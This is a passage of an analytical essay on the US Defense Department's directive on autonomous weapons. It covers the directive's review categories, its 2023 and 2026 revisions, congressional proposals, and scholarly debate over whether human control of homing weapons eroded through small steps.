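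Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to anything other than the target. At the second, they look for evidence that crews understand the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, though they still need testing and a legal review. The exemption also covers some supervised defensive systems and some non-lethal weapons.

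If the US were buying the weapons from earlier sections today, the 2023 text would probably sort them like this:

| Weapon | Probable category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Outside the directive, because a person guides it | No |
| CAPTOR mine | Outside the directive, because it is a mine | No |
| Harpoon fired at a ship that the crew has located | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Autonomous, but supervised and defending an installation | No |
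| Brimstone on radar alone, searching for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous, because the crew has chosen only a class of target | Yes |
| Harpy | Autonomous, for the same reason | Yes |

Whether a weapon needs review depends on more than how much people decide. A CAPTOR mine attacks with nobody involved, yet the directive doesn't apply to it. A Brimstone would need two approvals even if its crews nearly always used laser guidance, because the department also reviews weapons that merely have an autonomous mode.

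A HARM fired before any radar has appeared is harder to classify. If the crew believes that a particular battery is at the site, it has arguably selected an individual target. If the crew only expects some radar of that type to switch on near the bombers' route, it has selected a class of target, and the missile looks autonomous for that shot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither edition of the directive explains what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

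Some flexibility is reasonable, because a Patriot crew facing dozens of ballistic missiles can't give each one the attention that a drone pilot should give a minibus. But an undefined standard is little help to an inquiry. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, a soldier made the final decision to fire based on a computer's label and an unanswered radio signal. One official could call that appropriate for a crew that thought it was under attack, while another could say that nobody had exercised any judgment, and the directive gives no way to decide between them. The standard also doesn't require anybody to be watching when the weapon strikes. A commander may exercise the judgment hours earlier, by choosing where a weapon will search.

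The directive bans no type of weapon and only adds a layer of review, but people often think it is stricter. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 edition the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Some leaders inside the department also treated it as a barrier to building them. In June 2026 a defence official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, still said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Neither edition requires this, and the department defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without an operator's involvement.

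Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. According to a 2019 congressional report that Kahn cites, no weapon was known to have gone through it. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The department may have had nothing that needed review, or it may have reviewed weapons in secret. Programme managers may also have kept their designs within the semi-autonomous category to avoid the extra approvals.

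### What the 2023 revision changed

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in 2023 without adding any major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to the news site Breaking Defense. Kahn also considers the revision mainly a clarification. But some of the smaller changes affect how far a weapon's development can go before a senior official reviews it.

One change requires officials to hold a new review if an upgrade makes an existing weapon autonomous, or if changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings take it beyond what they approved. They compare the weapon with the approved version, so a series of small upgrades should eventually trigger a review. Suppose they approve a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres, and each yearly upgrade adds 20%. After four upgrades, it searches more than 20 square kilometres, over twice the approved area. A semi-autonomous weapon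 has no approved version to compare with, so its search area can double in the same way without a senior review, as long as an operator still selects the target.

The 2023 edition also omits a sentence about drones that lose contact with their operators. In 2012 the Department of Defense said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not respond to a lost link by selecting and attacking new targets. The omission probably makes little difference to the rules, because a drone that picks new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and should need senior review anyway. But jamming has pushed drone makers in Ukraine towards autonomy, and engineers now have to work out from the definitions what the 2012 edition stated plainly.

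The revision also made waivers easier to request. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 edition, three named officials could request this waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request it, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although the directive still requires one elsewhere.

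Other changes made the text stricter. The 2012 edition required a weapon to complete an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or request more input. The 2023 edition extended this rule to the area of the attack. It also defined a "specific target group" for the first time, as a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target or a particular model of tank or aircraft doesn't qualify.

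### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security tests that definition with a hard case. Aerial scouts spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks?

Suppose the flight takes ten minutes, so the drones arrive half an hour after the sighting. Suppose also that the brigade selected ten tanks, each able to travel 20 kilometres an hour across country. When the drones arrive, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was sighted, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If that area also contains 30 enemy tanks of the same model from other units, a drone that attacks the first match it finds has a one-in-four chance of hitting one of the ten that the brigade selected.

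The ten tanks were a specific target group when the brigade launched the drones, but "tanks of this model in this area" is not one. Just Security interprets the directive's examples as a hint that very broad categories are too loose, but the directive excludes general classes outright. The directive doesn't cover what happens when the formation has gone and the drones can recognise only the model.

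The brigade could argue that the drones are still semi-autonomous because it selected those ten tanks, whatever shape they were in, and intends to hit no others. The definition depends on intention. For missiles that lock on after launch, it also depends on procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the basket. "Maximize" sets no minimum, so a 25% chance could qualify if it was the highest available that day.

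The case against is stronger. At those odds, three out of four hits would be on tanks nobody had selected, so the brigade's choice would have little influence on what the drones destroyed. The rule on time and area also implies that a weapon should break off or ask for help once it can't attack as its commander intended. That works well if the commander has said to attack the tanks only while they are together, but does little if the order was to destroy them anywhere in the valley.

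A more recent sighting would largely solve the problem. If scouts see the tanks still together five minutes before the drones arrive, each tank can move only 1.7 kilometres, and the circle shrinks to about nine square kilometres. If the other tanks are spread evenly, about one of them would be inside it, and the chance of hitting a selected tank would rise to more than 90%. The drones and their software are the same in both cases, so whether the attack is semi-autonomous in any useful sense depends on the age of the sighting, which the directive does not limit.

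The distinction is easy to ignore partly because a commander may not care which enemy tank a drone hits. It matters more if a friendly unit nearby uses the same model of tank, as often happens in Ukraine, or if some of the crews are surrendering. Just Security adds that if the drones then violated the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

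### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud argues that the semi-autonomous category in the 2012 edition exempts weapons that in fact select targets. Such a weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, and an operator can select the target before the weapon starts searching. When the weapon finds an object, it must decide whether that object is the one the operator meant. Gubrud sees this as delegating a fatal decision to a machine, whatever the operator did beforehand.

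The main example is the anti-ship missile LRASM. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics competition whether it was autonomous and got no answer. A New York Times reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous, so it didn't need senior review.

Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz replied that the human's decision is what counts. If a person has decided to attack particular targets, they argued, the weapon is carrying out that decision. They added that if a weapon as old as the German T5 torpedo of 1943 counts as autonomous, the whole debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the fuss is about future weapons, and that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* could qualify as semi-autonomous.

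We can test the reply by asking whether the weapon could hit something that fits its target description and still have hit the wrong target. If a crew sends LRASM after one cruiser and the missile hits another of the same class, it has hit the wrong ship, and an inquiry could establish that. But if a unit sends a Harpy to attack any radar of a certain type, every radar of that type is a correct target. The operator's choice therefore limits LRASM in a way it doesn't limit a Harpy, and Scharre and Horowitz are right to treat the two differently.

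But that choice affects the outcome only if the seeker can recognise the chosen ship or the crew can keep other ships out of its view. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because crews have procedures for this, but it doesn't state how well the procedures must work. In the busiest sea in the earlier calculation, a missile that did not discriminate between ships had a 14% chance of hitting the intended warship after a half-hour flight. Gubrud's objection is strongest here, because the definition contains no figure that would rule out that shot.

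Gubrud also worried that questions left open in the 2012 edition, such as whether an operator could select targets by type, would get more permissive answers as technology improved. On that question, the 2023 revision was stricter. Its new definition of "target selection" was less helpful. In 2012 the term meant determining that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. Since 2023 it has meant the "identification" of a target for engagement, but a semi-autonomous weapon's software is also allowed to identify potential targets.

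Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, and then list the existing types that governments could keep. Gubrud would ban LRASM. For weapons that automate most of an attack, Gubrud would also require an operator to decide each time whether sensor data showed the selected target, and the weapon to keep an encrypted record of that decision. A missile can't meet the first requirement once jamming has cut its link to the operator. The record is more practical, because the missile could send it at launch or before losing contact, and governments wouldn't first have to agree on what autonomy means.

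### The 2026 order to revise the directive

By June 2026 the Pentagon was already removing other limits on military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

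On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also instructed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. This instruction weakens one possible check on what the Pentagon delegates to software, which is the supplier's own rules.

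The memorandum doesn't specify which definitions the Pentagon should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that definition to every missile in flight, it would have to give up missiles without a data link. The definition more likely means that a force should notice a system's errors and correct them before using it again. The memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so whether that phrase stays depends on the people drafting the update.

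Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week later (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a target recommendation from software. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. This is plausible, and some analysts suspected a similar trap, without proof, after the HARM accident in Sofia.

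Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 edition, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but that incentive has limits. The Army knew of close calls with the Patriot in 1991 and still widened its use of the automatic mode.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it may have completed one without releasing it. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the changes may never become public.

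The Pentagon is meanwhile organising its forces for autonomous weapons. At the end of September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for initial operations by October 2027. Its milestones include nominating a commander, creating career fields for robotics and consulting Congress about the command's powers. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't legislate.

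An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised doubts about how closely the department follows its existing AI guidance. The office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

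Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. But the directive relies on this kind of follow-up. It requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles, from which the tenets evolved, and it makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon. Stricter definitions in the directive would achieve little if nobody had time to apply them.

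### The defence bill

Congress could put the rules into law, which a defence secretary can't rewrite. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

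Collecting reports of near misses could have helped in 2003, when a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks and nobody warned the units in Kuwait. Another provision would make the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills, a concern Hawley raised about Patriot crews. Manual control is harder to require for every weapon, because operators can't control an older Harpoon after launch. The rule's effect would depend on which weapons it covers.

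The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions and against an enemy that adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the details to the department. If the House wording prevails, Congress will add little to what Trump has already ordered.

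The bill was still unfinished in early December, so Congress could change or remove the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December Congress was still considering whether to add chip controls to the bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026).

### Planning software and the Minab strike

The directive explicitly excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Suppose a headquarters uses software that combines satellite images with intercepted signals. The software lists a building as a barracks, ranks it against other targets and suggests a time to attack. An officer approves the list, and an aircraft drops a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates. The bomb needs no senior review because it doesn't select anything. The software played a large part in choosing the building and the time of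 attack, but it is also exempt from review because it isn't a weapon.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and a co-author propose closing this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They argue mainly that the department's definition already depends on what a system does, so its physical form shouldn't matter. Just Security also argues that the update should cover AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare".

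In their proposal, Bondar and her co-author put more weight on getting the US to experiment with autonomy sooner than on caution, because Russia is learning from each use of its own systems in Ukraine. They expect planning software to start making targeting decisions without an operator, and they want the rules to be ready when it does.

Their definition leaves out software that waits for a person's approval, as the software at the headquarters in the example did. Elsewhere they describe the scope more broadly, as any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include software that only recommends targets, and perhaps much else. Three senior officials could hardly review every such program twice, and again after each major change. A lighter check might work, such as a limit on how old a program's data can be before someone has to confirm it.

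According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would bar the armed forces from planning attacks with AI unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would cover planning software without classifying it as a weapon, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

A strike early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows why the gap matters. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) says the strike in Minab killed about 120 children.

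Accounts differ on whether AI contributed. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

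Old data could have caused the strike with or without AI. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have found the school still listed as a military site. Only a different source, such as a recent photograph, could have exposed the mistake. The second Patriot radar in 2003 likewise added little as a check if both radars were picking up the same interference.

AI could still have made the mistake more likely by producing targets faster than people could check them. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a new one comes up every 86 seconds on average. Spending ten minutes on each target would take seven people working around the clock, and spending an hour on each would take about 42. Planners may also have checked many targets before the war began, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody had time to look. And if officials ignored warnings about the school, a review of the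 software would not have prevented that.

If Amodei is right that a person made the final decision, the CSIS definition would not have covered the system. The records that the Senate bill would require might be more useful here, because they could show whether software proposed the school as a target, only ranked a target that people had listed years earlier, or had no part in the strike.

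## Did oversight erode through small accepted steps?

In all six families of homing weapons, a choice that a person once made during an attack came to depend on a sensor. The seventh case, the US directive, regulates such transfers.

| Case | Decision that moved | Reason | Restraint that replaced the operator | Error on record | Rule changed afterwards | Step reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
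| Homing torpedoes, 1943–45 | Which vessel to hit | Aircraft couldn't hit submerged U-boats, and U-boats struggled to hit escorts | A depth limit on Fido; a 500-metre run before the T5 began to home | Possibly HMS Biter; a T5 forced U-862 to crash-dive | German crews had to dive after firing, possibly because of near misses | No. The Mark 27 dropped Fido's protection for surface ships |
| Anti-ship missiles | Which ship in the search area to hit | Targets lay beyond the horizon | A seeker that switches on late; people who clear the area | Atlantic Conveyor, 1982; Jagvivek, 1988 | None known | In part. Crews can retarget the Block II+ Harpoon in flight |
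| Anti-radiation weapons | When to attack and, with Harpy, which radar | Radar crews switched off to escape | The radar's distinctive signal; limits on time and area | USS Worden, 1972; Sofia, 1999; a Patriot radar, 2003 | Commanders promised reviews but announced no new limit on the missiles | In part. With Harop, a person selects the target |
| Anti-armour weapons | Which vehicle to hit | Planners expected more tanks than crews could pick out | A small search area; a target description; self-destruction | Duds and harm to civilians in Yemen | None known. The cluster munitions treaty came earlier | Yes for Brimstone, which gained a laser mode in 2008, but the radar-only mode remains |
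| Air defence missiles | What a radar contact is and, in automatic mode, whether to fire | Missiles arrive too fast for a crew to examine each one | An operator who can refuse or abort | Flight 1812, 2001; a Tornado and an F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot crews needed Air Force approval for each shot | Yes for Patriot's authority to fire, but the automatic mode remains |
| Drones in Ukraine and Russia | The final approach and, in some drones, which object to hit | Jamming; too few pilots | A pilot marks the target, or planners set a place and kinds of object | Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, 2026, though perhaps not from a mistaken target | None known | No, but Ukraine apparently didn't expand its 2024 test of drones that chose targets |
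| US directive, 2012–26 | None directly; it settles which weapons need senior approval | Weapon designers asked what the Pentagon would allow | Two senior reviews; "appropriate levels of human judgment" | None public | The Pentagon tightened some definitions in 2023; President Trump ordered another revision in 2026 | Undecided |

Patriot is the only weapon here whose mistakes clearly led to a strict new limit on firing. Brimstone gained its laser mode for other reasons, so mistakes did little overall to restore human control.

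### How use sets the standard

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, scholars of international relations, have set out the erosion thesis most fully. They use "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate, written or unwritten. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) describes two ways norms form. Diplomats can negotiate them, as governments have tried at the United Nations since 2014. Engineers and crews can also create them by building, testing and using weapons, usually without discussing what this implies for human control.

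Militaries adopt automated weapons faster than diplomats negotiate rules for them. At least 89 armed forces operate air defence systems, many of which can track and fire at targets automatically. Diplomats now trying to define "meaningful human control" have to deal with governments that have relied on such weapons for decades and don't want a definition that would outlaw them.

Bode and Watts give an example from American law. Since 1987 Congress has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody defined the phrase, and the Army's habits determined what it meant. According to John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns, the law had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems, and having a "warm body" at the control station was enough to satisfy it.

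Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to software that recommends targets. Bode calls the present standard of human control "not intentional", because it built up over decades as many governments designed and used weapons. As a first remedy, Bode wants governments to specify the purpose of the person in the loop, which might be to catch errors, take responsibility, slow the process down or protect human dignity. Catching errors requires time and independent information, which someone who only has to take responsibility may not need.

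Some of the best evidence for this mechanism comes from an opponent of the thesis, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive in 2023. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the US has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. Weapons already in service thus limited which new rule the US would accept, much as Bode and colleagues describe. Horowitz sees no problem with this because he considers those weapons acceptable. The two sides disagree more about whether existing practice was good enough than about whether practice sets the standard.

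### Roff's survey of 284 weapons

In the first three years of the UN talks, delegates typically mentioned only two or three weapons in service that might count as autonomous, such as Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes the database of 284 weapon systems that Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, produced in response.

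Roff covered weapons in service from the main manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, the five largest arms exporters. For each weapon, Roff recorded whether it had each of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Roff then combined the results into three indices:

- self-mobility, the ability to move without help;
- self-direction, which concerns identifying targets;
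- self-determination, which covers setting goals, planning and communicating.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports that homing was the earliest targeting technology and is now widespread. The article dates the first homing missiles to the 1960s, but the Sidewinder missile was in combat by 1958, and the Fido torpedo had been homing on submarines since 1943.

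The survey supports Bode and colleagues' important point that while diplomats were discussing a handful of weapons, the biggest exporters were already selling many that did part of the targeting themselves. It is weaker evidence that people had lost control, because a list of capabilities doesn't show how crews used the weapons. A pilot who locks a homing missile on to a visible aircraft knows far more about what the missile will hit than a ship's crew that fires one along a bearing.

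Roff's survey includes only weapons in service, so it also leaves out those that armed forces rejected, such as the loitering munition LOCAAS. Bode and Watts report that the database can no longer be downloaded, so other researchers can't easily check or update the coding.

### How much control was there to lose?

Horowitz objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. On this view, the judgment that matters comes before launch, when a commander authorises force and an operator decides to fire. Horowitz had already pointed out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that if homing counts as selecting and engaging a target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. How much oversight was lost therefore depends partly on definitions, which are also why Gubrud and the Pentagon disagree about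 semi-autonomous weapons.

The objection works well for torpedoes but badly for drones. Once an aircrew had dropped a weapon, they could not recall it, whether it was a depth bomb or a Fido homing torpedo. But the pilot of an early first-person-view drone could turn it away until the last moment, so a drone that completes its attack after losing contact has taken over a decision that a person used to make.

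The objection also leaves open how much a person must know before launch. Horowitz describes three cases in which a human is accountable:

1. A sailor switches a ship's Phalanx gun to automatic because too many missiles are approaching.
2. A pilot launches a future air-to-air missile whose software looks for a target after launch.
3. A commander sends out uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft launch missiles at any bombers they identify.

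The sailor is defending one ship and can see the raid, while the commander may be approving attacks on bombers that nobody has yet detected. Both exercise human judgment, but the commander's decision leaves room for many more mistakes. Horowitz also defends the future missile by comparing it to the AIM-120, which is already in service, and says the main difference is a smarter seeker. According to the erosion thesis, this is how new weapons win acceptance, although Horowitz makes the comparison openly and gives reasons for it.

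Horowitz's 2016 essay separates munitions from platforms, such as aircraft that choose what to fire at, and from systems that would plan whole operations. Munitions worried him least because a person still decides to launch each one. But he accepted that a cruise missile able to loiter for days could raise new questions, and that the risk of failure grows as a machine does more of the work of telling targets apart.

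Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, challenges the idea that handing over the choice of target matters in itself. Suppose one operator identifies an enemy fighter from particular information, while another draws a box on a map and tells a weapon to attack anyone in it who fits an equally well-founded description. Davidovic sees no clear moral difference between the two methods and would choose whichever works better.

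The comparison depends on the information being equally good, which is harder to achieve across a whole area. Suppose software recognises 99% of enemy vehicles and wrongly accepts 1% of others. An operator points it at one vehicle that has an even chance of being an enemy, based on other intelligence. If the software accepts the vehicle, that chance rises to 99%. Now suppose the operator draws a box around five enemy vehicles and 500 others. The software will accept about five of each, so an accepted vehicle has only about a 50% chance of being an enemy. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the operator has no separate reason to suspect each vehicle.

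Davidovic also doubts that a person who approves each target always has real control. Developers test a weapon with its operators, and if the operators reject correct recommendations, the developers may change the display. In Davidovic's example, testers distrust the software whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. Developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers then agree with the software more often. The change improves accuracy in the test, but it also makes operators more likely to agree when the software is wrong. This problem is related to the automation bias in Patriot crews. Bode and Watts want international law to require meaningful control, but Davidovic warns that such a requirement may produce only the appearance of control.

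### Does better accuracy make up for the loss?

Work argues that guided weapons carry out human intentions more reliably than unguided ones, and that better software could reduce people's mistakes in identifying targets. In an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that Work cites, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors.

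This shows that misidentification by people causes serious harm, but not that machines would do better. People identified nearly all the targets in Afghanistan, so they would have made most of the mistakes even if machines had been worse at the job. For example, if people make 990 identifications and get 2% wrong, they make about 20 mistakes, while a machine that makes ten and gets 10% wrong makes one. A fair comparison needs error rates for both people and machines on similar targets in similar conditions.

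Work also cites Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The commanders were dealing with enemy gunboats and what they thought was an enemy aircraft, and Work suggests that better software for combining information might have prevented the disaster. Bode and Watts note that the ship's instruments displayed the aircraft's flight correctly but the crew disregarded them. More automation might have helped the Vincennes crew, who trusted their equipment too little, but it wouldn't have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted theirs too much and already believed a false label.

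Even if Work is right about accuracy, Bode and colleagues could also be right about control. Fido sank submarines more often than depth charges did, but the crew that dropped it had less say over which vessel it attacked. A government might reasonably accept that exchange. The thesis is that governments made many such exchanges without considering how much control they were giving up overall.

### Norms that develop with the weapons

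In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also write that autonomous weapons are entering the battlefield "one small automated step at a time". They conclude, however, that this is inevitable, because armed forces want faster weapons and fewer casualties and because civilian industry will develop much of the technology anyway.

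They sketch how this might happen with an armed robot that protects soldiers in a town. At first the robot points out a threat and a soldier decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. A later version might ask for approval only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. An enemy could jam the link between robot and soldier, so engineers might remove the link and let the robot act by itself. Drone makers in Ukraine later followed much of this path, also because of jamming.

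Anderson and Waxman oppose a treaty ban because they think it would fail and might prevent the development of weapons that spare civilians. They want governments to apply the existing laws of war, review each new weapon and gradually agree on standards. Anderson calls this a "gradualist" approach to regulation in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Opinio Juris, 2012).

Anderson and Waxman, however, argue that legal and ethical limits have to come early. In an essay published by the Hoover Institution, they warn that designs will become hard to change once engineers have committed to them. They also concede that when functions pass to machines in increments, it is hard to tell when a weapon has too much autonomy. This is close to Bode's worry about unplanned standards. The main difference is that Bode and Watts want binding law to set minimum requirements, while Anderson and Waxman trust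 a series of reviews to keep pace.

The American record gives mixed support to Anderson and Waxman's approach. Regulation did develop along with the technology. By 2009, according to Work, weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it would allow, and the Pentagon published its answer in 2012 and revised it in 2023. But Anderson and Waxman also urged the US to resist its habit of secrecy, because other governments need to see its standards in order to share them. The Pentagon won't discuss its senior reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't judge whether reviewers have stopped any.

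Their claim that automation is inevitable also goes further than the history they cite supports. An advantage in combat makes a weapon hard to prohibit but does not guarantee that it will be adopted. Although legal limits on submarines and military aircraft eroded, the ban on poison gas largely held, and US military lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons.

### Were the steps small?

Some of the largest transfers happened in one step, as with Fido, the original Brimstone and sensor-fuzed submunitions.

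The small-steps account better fits the progression from Shrike to pre-emptive HARM shots. It also fits drones, which may need only new software to go from holding a target to choosing one. It fits air defence only partly. Bode and Watts describe the delegation of tasks in area defence systems as happening "in strides rather than in giant leaps", but Patriot had an automatic mode from the start, and the Army's use of it grew gradually.

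A small engineering change can have large consequences. The Mark 27 was little more than a modified Fido, but it endangered ships that Fido had not. Crews could fire a HARM before a radar appeared, with no change to the missile. Reviewers who look only for new hardware or software would miss such changes. To judge the size of a step, they need to ask which decision shifted to the weapon and how many objects it could now hit by mistake.

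Some steps also went in the other direction, but the reversals in the table rarely removed the older capability. People mostly regained a choice about how to use the weapon, and a commander can reverse that choice much faster than engineers could rebuild a capability they had removed.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim. Over time, armed forces acquired weapons that could do more of the targeting, but how much they delegated rose and fell depending on the war they were fighting and the rules they set.

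### Did it happen quietly?

Governments often bought or approved these weapons openly, as with Brimstone and the submunitions that the cluster munitions treaty exempts. The US Navy hid Fido from the public, but the officials who ordered it knew it would choose what to follow.

The public was sometimes misinformed. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials said Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share below 9%. Part of the gap arose because officials counted a Patriot as successful if it exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed. Bode and Watts say that Patriot's publicised success helped prepare the way for using the automatic mode again in 2003. If the congressional figure was right, the Army's confidence was based partly on an overstated success rate.

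Manufacturers also change how they describe their weapons. Before the UN report of 2021, STM advertised the Kargu-2 drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. It now says that an operator carries out the drone's strikes. Bode reports that most loitering munitions appear to have an unused ability to attack without approval. An army could start using it without buying a new weapon, so there might be no public decision to object to.

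"Quietly" therefore describes how forces used their weapons better than how they bought them. Forces shifted to firing HARMs at radars that had not yet appeared, and used Patriot's automatic mode more widely, through tactics and training that the public rarely saw. Rules of engagement are usually secret and can change during a war. Bode's phrase "not intentional" is too strong for individual weapons, since officials chose most of them for clear military reasons. The phrase is more convincing for the combined result, because the directive and the treaty each dealt with part of the problem and no government seems to have reviewed all these transfers together.

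### What the incidents can't show

Most evidence about human control comes from disasters, as it does in the air defence cases that Bode and Watts studied. They note that people usually scrutinise standards of control only after a failure.

Even when somebody has counted the launches, the error rate depends on whether the errors are divided by engagements or by flights. Patriot crews made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. The Army called that 18% rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. A commander can use the rate per engagement to judge how far to trust a decision to fire, and a pilot can use the rate per sortie to judge how dangerous the batteries were. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate.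 If each had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

For most of the other weapons, nobody has published both the number of launches and the number of mistakes. NATO counted the HARMs it fired in 1999, but a shot that hit nothing could still be useful, so it is unclear what should count as an error.

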